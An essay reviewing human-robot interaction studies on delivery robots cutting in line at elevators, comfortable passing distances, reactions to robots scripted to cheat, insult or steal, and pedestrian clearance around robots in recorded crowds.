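Milgram also placed assistants in the queue who silently let the intruder in ahead of them. When two of them stood between the intruder and the next real customer, objections fell to 5%. That customer lost as much time as before but had watched two people accept the intrusion. PsyBlog lists Milgram's explanations for people's general reluctance to object: people in a line all face the same way and hardly form a group, anyone who leaves the line to protest may lose their place, and a fight would delay everybody.

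People also object less when an intruder seems to have an excuse. *Revisiting Milgram’s 1978 “Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines” Experiment* recounts a later experiment at Grand Central in which a stranger pushed in front of someone in line. This drew an objection 37% of the time when the person behind the intruder was last in line, and 60% of the time when two others stood behind that person. When the intruder acted as a friend of somebody further ahead, the objection rates were 10% and 13%.

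People can mind a great deal without showing it. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans queuing overnight for a concert how they would react to various intrusions. Across two surveys, of 238 and 206 fans, respondents expected to be just as upset by someone pushing in behind them as by someone pushing in ahead, according to the summary in Jarrett (2008), *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*. Milgram's customers rarely acted when someone pushed in a little further up the line, even though this cost them a place. So one would expect little protest in a lobby when a robot boards out of turn, even if several people resent it.

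### A delivery robot that cuts in, yields or keeps the order

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line*, staged the elevator case with a real delivery robot, 69 cm high and already in commercial use in South Korea. A researcher steered it by hand. The 30 participants, mostly in their twenties, met it one at a time at an elevator which, they learned, could carry only one person or one robot because of its weight limit. Each went through three versions in random order:

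- Cutting in: the participant reached the elevator first, but the robot boarded first.
- Yielding: the robot reached the elevator first, but stayed put while the participant boarded.
- First come, first served: the participant reached the elevator first and boarded first.

The same 30 people also played the customer. They sat in an office, ordered an item through an app, and watched 35 seconds of video from the robot's point of view, in which it behaved in one of the same three ways. In a fourth version they saw only a progress bar. After each version they filled in seven-point scales, on which higher is better:

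| Role and measure | Cutting in | Yielding | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander: acceptance | 4.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Bystander: sociability | 3.46 | 4.84 | 5.00 |
| Bystander: perceived speed | 3.07 | 4.94 | 5.51 |
| Customer: acceptance | 5.69 | 5.59 | 5.79 |
| Customer: sociability | 5.30 | 5.16 | 5.23 |
| Customer: perceived speed | 5.74 | 5.26 | 5.43 |
| Customer: service quality | 5.81 | 5.78 | 5.93 |

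As bystanders, people clearly preferred the robot that did not cut in. Cutting the queue lowered acceptance by more than a point, though even the queue-cutting robot scored slightly above the middle of the scale. Yielding and first come, first served did not differ significantly on any measure, but a study with 30 participants could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders expect a robot only to respect the order, not to yield. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the participant boarded first in both well-rated versions and the robot boarded first in the badly rated one. People may have been judging whether the robot kept to the queue, or simply whether they got the elevator. Separating these explanations would have required a version in which the robot arrived and boarded first. Bystanders should accept that robot about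 as readily as one that yields if they care about order, but rate it much lower if they think people should always go before machines.

The staging also removed most of what makes a real lobby awkward. The experimenter pressed the button, marks on the floor fixed where each party stood, and participants had instructions to wait if the robot set off towards the elevator first. There was no crowd, so nobody had to work out who was next. Each trial ended once the doors closed behind whoever boarded, so nobody experienced the consequences of losing their turn.

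### Did the customers agree?

Customers gave the queue-cutting robot slightly higher average scores than the yielding one on all four measures, and no difference between the three behaviours was statistically significant. These scores do not support Kim and colleagues' claim that both groups rated the robot higher when it yielded or kept the order and that the results therefore "demonstrate a normative consensus across stakeholders". Later in the same paper, the researchers themselves write that customers did not judge the robot by such fine-grained norms.

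The claim of consensus may come from the comparison with the progress bar. Only the yielding robot scored significantly higher than the bar on sociability and service quality. But the queue-cutting robot's averages on both measures were at least as far above the bar, and their lack of statistical significance is not evidence that customers liked it less than the yielding robot. Oddly, the progress bar scored highest on acceptance, at 6.23, but lowest on every other measure, and the paper does not explain why.

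The customers did want to see what was going on. They perceived the delivery as faster with any of the three videos than with the progress bar, although all four versions took the same time. The same people minded queue-cutting when they stood at the elevator but hardly noticed it when they watched from the office, so the difference must come from their role or from watching on a screen, not from different people holding different values.

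This finding removes one reason for operators to let a robot jump the queue, because customers gave it no significant credit for doing so. But each clip lasted 35 seconds, so no customer got a meal sooner because the robot had jumped the queue, or later because it had waited. Hungry people who could see that the robot's waiting had delayed their meal by six minutes might answer differently.

### Asking for the elevator

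A robot can also ask to go first. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) tested this online in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, with 335 participants who watched first-person videos. Participants were asked to imagine that they lived in a high-rise, were carrying heavy shopping and were short of time. In the scenario, they call an elevator that has room for only one of them and a humanoid robot, which arrives after they do with a food delivery and stops next to the elevator.

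Babel and colleagues varied three things. Participants first read either that the robot gives priority to humans or that it will not always do so. The robot then appealed ("Would you please let me go first?") or commanded ("Let me go first!"), adding in both cases that the food was getting cold. It then either went in or waited for the next ride. The researchers did not test the case where people expected the robot to go first but it waited, which left six groups of just over 50 people each.

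Everyone completed a round in which the robot made no request and then a round in which it did. In each round they chose between letting the robot go first and taking the elevator themselves. If the robot took the elevator, they had to watch it leave and wait 30 seconds in front of the screen, so that generosity had a small real cost. The following table gives the share of each group that chose to let the robot go first:

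| Participants expected the robot to | Request | Robot then | No request | With request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | appeal | waited | 38% | 68% |
| go first | appeal | went first | 48% | 83% |
| wait | appeal | went first | 34% | 62% |
| wait | command | waited | 34% | 50% |
| go first | command | went first | 40% | 65% |
| wait | command | went first | 34% | 56% |

Average willingness to give way across the six groups rose from 38% without a request to 64% with one. The request probably caused most of the increase, but the round with the request always came second, so some people may have given way because they had gone first in the previous round or because they now knew the wait was short.

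Participants rated the appeal as more polite than the command, accepted and trusted the robot more after it, and felt less reactance, the mixture of anger and defiance that people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. Babel and colleagues conclude that the appeal was no more effective, because none of three comparisons between matching groups reached significance. But all three gaps favoured the appeal, and each comparison involved only about 110 people. Averaging the groups gives 71% for the appeal and 57% for the command. With about 167 people on each side, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred experiments, so on this reading the polite wording did work better.

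The researchers emphasise the 83% in the table and take it as a sign that people may need a new mindset, in which they see service robots more as equals. One group's result is weak support for that conclusion. The 83% was not significantly higher than the 68% who gave way to a polite robot that they expected to wait, or the 65% who gave way to a commanding one that they expected to go first. Even before the robot asked for anything, people who expected it to be assertive were somewhat more willing to give way, at about 44% compared with 35%.

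Participants were more willing to give way to a person than to the robot. After an appeal, 68% gave way to the robot, while 86% would have given way to human delivery staff they imagined behaving in the same way. After a command, the figures were 50% and 72%. However, everyone saw the same robot on the screen, while each participant could imagine a courier as likeable as they wished.

### Why acceptance fell but willingness to give way did not

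Participants accepted the robot less when it went first than when it waited. This seems to conflict with another result. Among participants who expected the robot to wait and heard no request, those who would see it go first were just as willing to give way as those who would see it wait.

Timing explains most of this result. Participants chose whether to give way before they saw what the robot did, and rated it afterwards, so its behaviour could affect their ratings but not their first choice. Two groups with the same expectation had seen exactly the same things when they made that choice, and any difference in it would have been due to chance.

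The second round is more informative because by then some participants had watched the robot take the elevator without asking and others had watched it wait. Among those who expected it to wait, about 59% of each group were willing to give way the next time. One rude act doesn't seem to have made people much less cooperative, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

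Acceptance also fell further among participants who chose to take the elevator themselves, only for the robot to go in anyway. After an appeal, their average acceptance score was −1.20, against 0.42 among those who had been willing to let the robot go first. Their reactance was 5.60, against 2.43. The pattern after a command was similar. The robot overruled the participants who had refused to let it go first, whereas the others had already agreed to it.

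This comparison is limited because people chose whether to refuse, and those who did may have disliked robots to begin with. A better test would compare people who refused and were overruled with people who refused and got the elevator. Still, the size of the gap suggests that asking politely does little good, and may even be insulting, if the robot ignores the answer.

### Signals at elevators and doorways

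Most people never discuss who will board an elevator first. *Robots Waiting for the Elevator* (Racca, Willamowski and colleagues, 2025) describes riders as showing their intentions by where they stand, so people can also read an intention into where a robot stops. A robot that stops in front of the doors appears to claim the next ride, even if its software selected the spot because it was unoccupied.

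After observing elevator use, Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators* that robots follow "machine-like" policies, which get the task done without disrupting people's routines, rather than imitate people too closely. In *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors*, Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023) then tried such policies in an in-person Wizard of Oz experiment where a delivery robot shared an elevator with a bystander.

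*Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, from NAVER LABS Europe, the lab behind this work, reports that participants liked a fixed waiting position because it was visible and predictable, but still wanted the robot to adapt when the situation changed. They also wanted it to announce its intentions clearly and in good time, especially when it intended to go first.

NAVER LABS Europe has since designed two gestures for boarding. To yield, the robot rolls slowly backwards while blue lights pulse. To claim priority, it edges forwards with an alert sound and a directional light. Most participants understood both. They found the backward movement polite and similar to what a person would do. The forward movement made the encounter faster, but it seemed aggressive and justified only in urgent cases. The lab gives no sample sizes or ratings, and it develops such robots itself, so its results are more useful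 as design hints than as measurements.

When a robot chose its own waiting place, people often read small adjustments, such as a turn on the spot or a pause triggered by the safety system, as deliberate. Some took a pause as an invitation and reclaimed their priority. If the robot then set off again, it would seem to cut in front of someone it had just appeared to let through, although no one had intended any rudeness. A log of arrival and boarding times would show the violation but not the misunderstanding that led to it.

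A robot that yields at a doorway loses a few seconds rather than a whole elevator ride, but it has to yield in the right place. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a scenario in which a person and a robot want to pass through a narrow doorway in opposite directions. If the person reaches the door first, the robot must wait outside, because stopping inside the door frame would block the way. In another scenario, the two meet at a crossing, both stop, and the person waves the robot on. A robot that always yields would keep waiting despite the gesture.

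In an airport-like setting, NAVER LABS Europe tested how a delivery robot could get people to clear its path. The robot began with soft beeps and faint lights, then made a clarifying movement and displayed a short request to step aside. Sound combined with text worked best, and the movements added little. People were more willing to help when they were blocking the robot themselves than when it asked them to move someone else's object.

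How a robot yields may matter more than the layout of the building. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) compared several ways for robots to yield to people during an evacuation, in spaces with and without niches. The robots' strategy clearly affected participants' answers to all eight questions, while the niches alone had almost no effect. In combination with the strategy, the niches affected only how delayed and how agitated people felt. An evacuation is a special case, though, and people fleeing a building may have little patience for a robot wherever it is.

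### Three policies

These experiments are relevant to three rules an operator could give a robot: always let people go first, keep the order of the queue, or ask for priority when its task is urgent.

A robot that always yields has the advantage of needing very little information. It doesn't have to remember who arrived when or distinguish a waiting guest from someone checking her phone, and if it misjudges the situation, it offends nobody by going last. In the elevator experiment by Kim and colleagues, bystanders accepted the yielding robot about as well as the one that kept the order. When the robot said nothing, most people in the online study intended to take the elevator, so yielding matches what they would do anyway.

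How long a robot waits if it always lets people go first depends on how busy the building is. Suppose an elevator comes once a minute and has room for either the robot or a person, and at lunchtime somebody is waiting next to the robot four times out of five when it arrives. The robot will wait for five elevators on average, or about five minutes. If somebody is there 19 times out of 20, the average rises to 20 minutes. While it waits, the robot takes up floor space near the doors and the meal it is carrying gets cold.

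Keeping the order limits this wait, because the robot lets only people who arrived before it go first. It also treats the absent customer fairly. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Human Behind the Robot* that cutting in front of a robot that queues for someone is much like cutting in front of that person. The 86 people they surveyed gave a robot more priority when they could see whom it represented. The U2 fans would presumably also want the robot to keep the order, since they cared about it even where it did not affect them.

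It is less certain that people would let a robot take its turn. In both elevator experiments, the robot went first only when it had arrived second, so neither tested whether bystanders accept a robot that goes first because it arrived first. NAVER LABS Europe reports from a survey that people do not always expect robots to follow human conventions about access, which could mean that they expect a robot to wait even when it arrived before them. Treating robots and people equally in a queue may also favour those who can afford a robot to stand in it. The researchers who defend the robot's place in the queue acknowledge this, and suggest that people would be more willing to queue behind a robot shopping for its disabled owner than behind one of a rich owner's many robots.

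Asking is the best-supported way to get the robot through quickly, since 71% of participants were willing to give way after a polite request. It also has a precedent among people. *Cutting in Lines* (Allon, 2016) criticises sociologists for treating every intrusion as a deviation, because queues can have accepted exceptions that benefit both the customers and the service. Shoppers who let someone with a single carton of milk go first lose a few seconds and save that person several minutes, and a hospital robot carrying an urgent drug has a far stronger claim to go first.

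It is less clear how much the reason matters. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which 60% of people let someone use a copying machine when asked without a reason, and 94% did when the person said they were in a rush. "Because I have to make copies", which adds almost nothing to the request, did nearly as well at 93%. But when Milgram's students asked subway passengers for their seats, 56% stood up for a student who gave no reason and only 37% for one who said it was hard to read a book standing. A poor reason can be worse than none when the favour is larger. Bystanders also cannot check whether a robot's delivery is urgent, and operators have a motive to call every request urgent because each one saves them time, so people who meet the same robot every day would soon stop believing it.

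The three rules can be combined. Keeping the order is a sensible default when the robot can tell who was first, and yielding is safer when it can't. Asking to go first is best reserved for deliveries whose delay would harm someone. Babel and colleagues warn that an assertive robot could pressure older people who need the elevator or anyone who cannot stand for long, and suggest that people should be able to refuse without fearing shame or other consequences. The robot should therefore accept the first "no" and wait for the next ride.

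## Experiments on personal space, rudeness and cheating

Besides staging disputes over elevators, researchers have driven robots past people at measured distances and programmed robots to insult people, cheat them and steal from them. People's comfort rises predictably with passing distance, mostly within the first 90 cm. Reactions to deliberate misbehaviour are harder to summarise because people's ratings, visible behaviour and bodily responses often don't match.

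### Ways to measure discomfort

In a stop-distance task, a robot drives towards a participant, who stops it at the closest distance that still feels comfortable. People typically keep 50 to 100 cm from a small humanoid robot, according to *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*. Programmers can use such distances directly. But Neef, Zabel and colleagues (2023) point out in *What is Appropriate?* that tests where participants control the robot are a limited guide to how they would react to one that moves by itself. Someone who can stop a robot at any moment may let it come closer than they would tolerate on a pavement.

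Researchers can instead have the robot pass at a set distance and ask people to rate the encounter afterwards. Ratings can reveal annoyance that an observer would not notice, but they depend on which question is asked. Neef and colleagues had robots drive past 80 people at 20 to 60 cm. After each pass, they asked about comfort, safety, expectations, general acceptance and whether the robot had come too close. The answers were correlated, but the ranking of the robots differed between questions. A box-shaped transport robot scored best of the three robots on the question about closeness and worst on comfort. The comfort difference was not statistically significant, and Germans rated this robot while mostly Americans rated the other two, so the reversal may have little to do with the robots.

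Sensors on the hand can pick up reactions that people do not report. Skin conductance rises briefly when the sweat glands become active, so researchers count its peaks. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it tends to fall when people are agitated. A common measure is

RMSSD = √[mean of (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)²]

where RRᵢ is the i-th interval between two beats. For intervals of 800, 840 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 40 and −50, which gives an RMSSD of about 45 milliseconds. Both signals measure arousal, and neither distinguishes an angry person from an amused one. Movement also disturbs the sensors, which is awkward in experiments where people walk around.

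Cameras and motion trackers can record whether someone steps back, veers away, frowns or speaks. Observation works well for studying bystanders, who wear no sensors and fill in no questionnaires, but a step aside is as hard to interpret in a laboratory as on a pavement.

### How comfort changes with distance

In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), 32 people walked along a line on the floor of a corridor 2.2 m wide while Pepper, a humanoid robot, drove past them in the opposite direction at 0.35 m/s. The distance between the centres of robot and person ranged from 50 to 130 cm in steps of 10 cm, and participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each of 36 passes.

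Average comfort was 4.12 at 50 cm and peaked at 6.65 at 110 cm. Up to 90 cm, every additional 10 cm made a significant difference, and beyond that none did. The researchers describe the relationship with an upside-down bell curve:

C(d) = 1 + a · (1 − e^(−d²/2σ²))

Here d is the passing distance, a is the maximum rise in comfort above the lowest score of 1, and σ sets how gradually comfort rises with distance. With the fitted a of 5.71 and a σ of about 39 cm, the formula gives a comfort of 4.2 at 50 cm, 6.0 at 80 cm and 6.6 at 110 cm. The first extra 30 cm therefore adds 1.8 points and the next 30 cm only 0.6.

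These distances were measured between centres, so the gaps people saw were smaller. According to Neggers and colleagues, 80 cm between centres left about 36 cm between the robot's body and the person's. By the same calculation, 50 cm left about 6 cm, and participants still rated those passes slightly above the middle of the scale. They may have tolerated such close passes because they had a line to walk on and could see that the robot kept to its own. Some navigation benchmarks count any distance of 0.5 m or more as compliant. If they measure between centres, the least comfortable pass in this experiment would count as fully compliant.

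The curve has no point at which a pass becomes unacceptable. Neggers and colleagues use a comfort rating of 6 as an example threshold, but say they chose it arbitrarily and that developers might accept a lower rating where a robot has to be efficient. Ratings also depended on the previous pass. Participants rated the same set of distances 6.19 on average when the robot passed further away each time, and 5.64 when it passed closer each time.

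### Speed and overtaking

In a second experiment, Neggers and colleagues used an industrial robot 1.21 m tall and analysed ratings from 21 people, who each experienced 48 passes. The robot drove at 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 or 1.7 m/s, at a planned distance of 60, 80, 100 or 120 cm. In some passes it came towards the participant. In others, at the two higher speeds only, it started from the same end of the room as the participant and tried to overtake.

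People were less comfortable when the robot passed faster, but distance affected comfort more. The effect size η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with a factor, was 0.26 for distance and 0.09 for speed. Comfort averaged 5.51 when the robot came towards people and 4.55 when it overtook them. Speed explains part of this gap, because the robot never overtook slowly, but people also rated overtaking lower at equal speeds.

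Neggers and colleagues suggest that people find overtaking less comfortable because they have to judge by ear where the robot is going. Their earlier experiment, *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, supports this, since people disliked a robot passing behind them more than one passing in front. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* found that people wanted more room in front than behind. The two results may be compatible, because in the second study the robot drove up to people instead of passing them.

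The robot often failed to overtake at 1.25 m/s because participants walked at about 1 m/s and the path was only 4.5 m long. Some of them therefore rated a robot that stayed just behind their shoulder, which may be worse than a quick overtake. In *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots*, participants rated a robot that followed them as more comfortable and less obtrusive at a social distance than at a personal one. A delivery robot only slightly faster than the pedestrians around it would spend a lot of time close behind them.

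Participants were also less comfortable when the robot overtook them on their right (4.21, against 4.89 on their left) and when it came towards them on their left (5.39, against 5.62 on their right). A mechanical fault explains this better than a norm about which side to pass on, because the robot drifted about 15 cm to its left during a run, which brought it closer to people in the two arrangements they rated lower.

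At the larger distances, people found 0.8 m/s more comfortable than the slowest speed, 0.35 m/s, possibly because they had to stand and wait for the slow robot to finish. They also walked a little more slowly when the robot was in the room. A robot that moves slowly along a corridor to avoid alarming people may annoy them with the delay.

Neggers and colleagues measured how much extra room people took. Participants added nearly 12 cm when the planned distance was 60 cm and less than 8 cm when it was larger, although the failed overtakes inflate both figures. After accounting for distance, speed and the other conditions, the analysis detected no relation between how far people moved away and how comfortable they said they were. One possible reason is that people who had made room for themselves no longer felt crowded. Their comfort ratings would then look fine even though they had done all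 the avoiding.

### How typical these experiments are

*Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2026) reviewed 39 experiments published between 2020 and 2025. Thirty took place in laboratories and only two outdoors. In 19, the people stayed in one place throughout, and only 11 measured comfort. None treated culture as a variable, even though Hall based his interpersonal distance zones on one small group of Americans.

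More than half of the studies varied a single factor (the review gives 23 in one place and 22 in another). Such experiments cannot show how factors combine. Neggers and colleagues varied several factors at once and found that speed made more difference when the robot came towards people than when it overtook them.

In *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found that methods varied widely and results were often inconsistent. They had to get some of the figures by email or estimate them from graphs. Individual studies report that age, gender, familiarity with robots and the robot's features affect the distance people keep, but *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* notes that meta-analysis has yet to show a consistent pattern.

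Inconsistent results can mean that a factor hardly matters or that small studies measured it badly. For now, the evidence that a robot should leave more room at higher speeds is stronger than the evidence that it should vary its distance by a person's gender or age.

### A robot that steals

A robot that passes too close may have misjudged the distance. In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, Lawrence (2023) studied violations that look deliberate by having people play a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. In this Wizard of Oz experiment, the 60 participants in the final sample took turns with the robot to find objects and believed they would earn two dollars for each one they found.

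For half of the participants, the robot broke a norm in each of its last four turns. It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", then used half of the participant's next turn to finish its own. Later it made a loud noise, although the experimenters had asked for quiet because of other researchers' audio work. Finally, it took a cup from the participant's bin, which cost them two dollars. In the control group, the robot gave up whenever it could not reach or find its object in time.

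| Measure (possible range) | Control group | Norm-breaking robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |

The evidence for increased discomfort is convincing. The evidence for lower trust and enjoyment is weaker, because Lawrence compared the groups on six measures, including general user experience, which showed no significant difference. Even if the violations had no effect, six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The groups also differed in who won. Participants typically beat the well-behaved robot, while the robot that stole often won by a single object, so some of the drop in enjoyment may be disappointment at losing.

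Two shorter publications report the same experiment and are not independent replications. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) covers the questionnaires. *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) adds behaviour and physiology. The 2025 article's summary describes the robot's perceived competence as "compromised", but the difference in competence reported in the thesis is well within what chance could produce.

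Participants distinguished between how bad a violation was and how much it bothered them. On average, they rated all four violations above the middle of the severity scale, but only the noise and the theft were significantly above it. Only the lost time and the theft, which affected them directly, scored above the middle for discomfort or agitation. A bystander may likewise disapprove of a robot that blocks someone else's way without feeling uncomfortable, so a questionnaire that asks only about comfort could miss that disapproval.

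### When faces, bodies and ratings disagree

Three coders watched videos of the scavenger hunt. People spoke more around the norm-breaking robot than the control group did and showed more anger, surprise and amusement, but they did not shift their posture, turn their heads or move their limbs significantly more. A system that tracked only these movements would have found little difference between the robot that behaved well and the one that stole.

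Lawrence obtained usable physiological data from only 25 of the 60 participants, mainly because of a faulty sensor and movement. For comparison, each participant had read a story and played *Fruit Ninja*, a fast tablet game, for four minutes each. Skin conductance peaked significantly more often during all four violations than during reading. In the control group, the frequency of peaks stayed close to the reading level over the same periods. Heart rate variability moved in the expected direction during the violations but did not differ significantly from reading.

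The heart-rate result may be weak only because the study had so few participants. Skin conductance during the violations, except while the robot was ramming the boxes, did not differ significantly from conductance during *Fruit Ninja*, which people presumably play for fun. A sudden loud noise would also make people's hands sweat whether or not it broke a norm. The sensors support the claim that the violations roused people, but the questionnaires are needed to show that people disliked them.

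Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, compared different kinds of misbehaviour. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. The first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20, the robot did something unusual, depending on the group:

- It cheated by changing its hand gesture and declaring itself the winner.
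- It swore.
- It told the participant that they were still bad at the game.
- It stretched its hand, as a harmless comparison.

All three norm violations produced far more emotional facial expressions than the hand stretch. People mostly looked amused when the robot swore at losing or insulted them, while cheating more often produced anger, confusion or surprise. Cheating also made people talk more during the two unusual rounds. Participants in the cheating group spoke 35% of their words in those rounds, compared with 15% in the insult group, 10% in the swearing group and 6.5% in the hand-stretch group. Someone who talked evenly throughout the 30 rounds would speak 6.7% of their words in any two of them, so the stretch had no effect on talking. The difference between cheating and insults fell just short of statistical significance.

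Afterwards, participants rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than any of the others. Counting emotional facial expressions would have given swearing and cheating similar scores, although people laughed at the swearing and distrusted the robot that cheated. However, the cheating robot also took a win away from the participant, which the swearing and insulting robots did not. People may have reacted so strongly to the cheating because they lost something. A robot that takes someone's place in a queue also causes a loss, so in that respect it is more like the cheating robot than the swearing one.

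It is not clear whether people hold robots to a stricter standard than each other. In *Making Appearances*, a study of how robots should approach people, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) found that people were more lenient towards a robot that violated a norm than towards a person who did. By contrast, Lawrence describes an experiment by Haring and colleagues in which people reacted more strongly to a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors than to a person who did. Whether the act looks intentional might explain the difference. A robot could come too close by mistake, but it seems unlikely to change its gesture to a winning one by accident. Joosse and colleagues also found that a robot can soften the effect of a violation by communicating its intent.

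### Watching a robot be rude to someone else

Participants in the games were the robot's opponents. Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, came closer to the position of a bystander. Each of 24 students sat at a table with an experimenter who played a fellow customer, while Pepper served them as a waiter. The robot and the experimenter followed scripts in which each was either polite or rude. The student took part in all four combinations and then rated them from 1 to 5:

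| Robot | Other customer | Robot's behaviour justifiable | Robot's behaviour socially acceptable | Student comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polite | polite | 4.63 | 4.58 | 4.21 |
| polite | rude | 4.12 | 4.50 | 3.17 |
| rude | rude | 3.21 | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| rude | polite | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.88 |

Students found the robot's rudeness much easier to justify when the customer had been rude first. Ten wrote that its rude response was unpleasant but understandable. But students also felt least comfortable in this scene. A robot programmed to return customers' rudeness could therefore win some sympathy and still make the room more unpleasant for everyone else.

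Averaged over the scenes, a rude robot lowered students' comfort by about 1.1 points, and a rude customer lowered it by about 0.8. Researchers studying complaints about a robot's manners in a real café would therefore also need to record how the customers behaved.

Besides watching, the students ordered refreshments themselves, and when the rude robot told the polite customer's table to clean up after "yourselves", it was addressing both the customer and the student. The students were taking a course in human-robot interaction and had programmed Pepper before, so they may have thought about the robot's behaviour more as designers than as customers.

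### Volunteers, passers-by and repeated encounters

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed to meet a robot, and many were students. Lawrence notes that the participants arrived with a positive attitude to technology and expected to enjoy themselves. In the second experiment by Neggers and colleagues, a taped line separated participants from the robot, and they were not allowed to cross it. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has no such line and no experimenter to ensure her safety, so she may be more wary than the ratings suggest. But participants who had to rate dozens of passes may have noticed differences that a pedestrian would ignore.

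The effects of distance and speed are the most likely to carry over to public spaces, because they do not depend on a game or a script. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* also found that pedestrians in recorded crowds leave more room around faster robots. The exact comfort scores are less likely to carry over. The reactions to cheating are even less likely to, because a robot in public seldom has an opponent, and a person loses time or space to it rather than a game.

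In most of these encounters, participants were also meeting the robot for the first time, and people might get used to it. The single-session experiments give mixed hints. In the rock-paper-scissors game, people reacted somewhat less to the same curse or insult the second time, and the students in the café became slightly more comfortable from scene to scene. But in the corridor experiment, people gave lower ratings in the second half, when Pepper was coming closer each time. In the scavenger hunt, each violation seemed more severe than the one before, but the theft always came last, so the increase may reflect the type of violation rather than growing impatience.

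*A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* (Walters, Oskoei and colleagues, 2011) tracked how close people let a robot come over several weeks. Most of the change occurred in the first two sessions, and preferences then stayed fairly steady for the remaining four weeks. A single-session experiment may therefore measure people's initial adjustment to the robot as well as their lasting preferences. Some participants temporarily wanted more distance again, apparently after the robot had malfunctioned, so familiarity may not last if the robot is unreliable.

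None of these experiments had people encounter the same robot in the same doorway every morning. People might get used to how close a robot comes and still lose patience with having to walk around it.

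## How pedestrians move around robots in recorded crowds

Recordings made in streets and on campuses show people on their way somewhere, whereas laboratory participants know that researchers are studying their reactions to a robot. Researchers can use the recordings to compare how people pass a robot with how they pass each other. Pedestrians and moving robots end up slightly further apart than two pedestrians do, but it is much less clear from the recordings who makes the extra room and why.

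### Four sets of recordings

In *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, published in August 2026, Dominik Wojcikiewicz, Aude Billard and Diego Paez-Granados analysed four public datasets from Europe, North America and Asia:

| Dataset | Place | Robot | Robot's speed | Moving pedestrians analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdBot | pedestrian zones in Lausanne | Qolo, a powered standing wheelchair with a rider | up to 4.7 km/h | about 12,000 |
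| SCAND | university campus in Austin, Texas | Spot (four legs) and Jackal (wheels) | mostly about 5.4 km/h | about 14,000 |
| JRDB | Stanford campus | JackRabbot (wheels) | mostly stationary | about 900 |
| SiT | streets, hallways and crosswalks in Seoul | Husky (wheels) | about 2.8 km/h | about 100 |

SiT contains only about 15 minutes of robot navigation, so nearly all the evidence on clearance comes from Europe and North America.

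A program labelled a pedestrian as interacting with the robot whenever she met two conditions. She had to be able to perceive the robot, and she had to be on course to come within 0.8 m of it, edge to edge, in 3 seconds or less if both kept their current velocity. The program judged perception by the angle between her walking direction and the direction of the robot. The largest angle that counted was 100° when the robot was within 0.5 m and 35° when it was more than 3 m away. For a distance d between these limits, it was

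α_max(d) = 100° − 26° · (d − 0.5)

Suppose a woman walks at 1.2 m/s straight towards a robot that is 5 m away and approaching at 0.8 m/s. The gap shrinks by 2 m every second and would reach 0.8 m after 2.1 seconds, so she counts as interacting with the robot. If the robot came up behind her, she wouldn't count as interacting with it until it was almost alongside, because she would be facing away from it.

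For comparison, Wojcikiewicz and colleagues chose pedestrians from the same recordings and applied the same rule to the people who met them. They also sorted the scenes into three levels of crowding. At the centre of the most crowded level, people had an average of 0.5 others per square metre around them, which is closer to a busy street than a packed platform.

### Similar movements, different distances

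The researchers expected pedestrians to react more strongly to robots than to each other, but found almost no difference in how they moved. In the CrowdBot dataset, turning rate typically differed by less than 2° per second and acceleration by less than 0.01 m/s², and jerk was similarly close. Sharp turns of more than 45° and speed changes of more than 2 km/h within a second followed much the same pattern around robots and people. The other datasets showed no clear sign of a difference either.

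Wojcikiewicz and colleagues conclude that people see a robot coming and make small adjustments early. This is plausible, but the method could have missed some reactions. The software smoothed each person's positions over 1.5 seconds, which would blur a brief flinch. Someone who changed course ten metres away might never be on a near-collision course, so the detour would not count as an interaction. The main results held under seven versions of the labelling rule, some of which extended further ahead.

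Distances differed more clearly. The researchers compared the gaps around the robot with the gaps around pedestrians who were interacting with it, and counted how often someone came within 0.3 m of each:

| Dataset | Measure | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND | extra clearance around the robot | 0.23 m | 0.13 m | 0.05 m |
| CrowdBot | extra clearance around the robot | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.08 m |
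| SCAND | intrusions per pedestrian for each one per robot | 10.07 | 2.68 | 1.25 |
| CrowdBot | intrusions per pedestrian for each one per robot | 2.29 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

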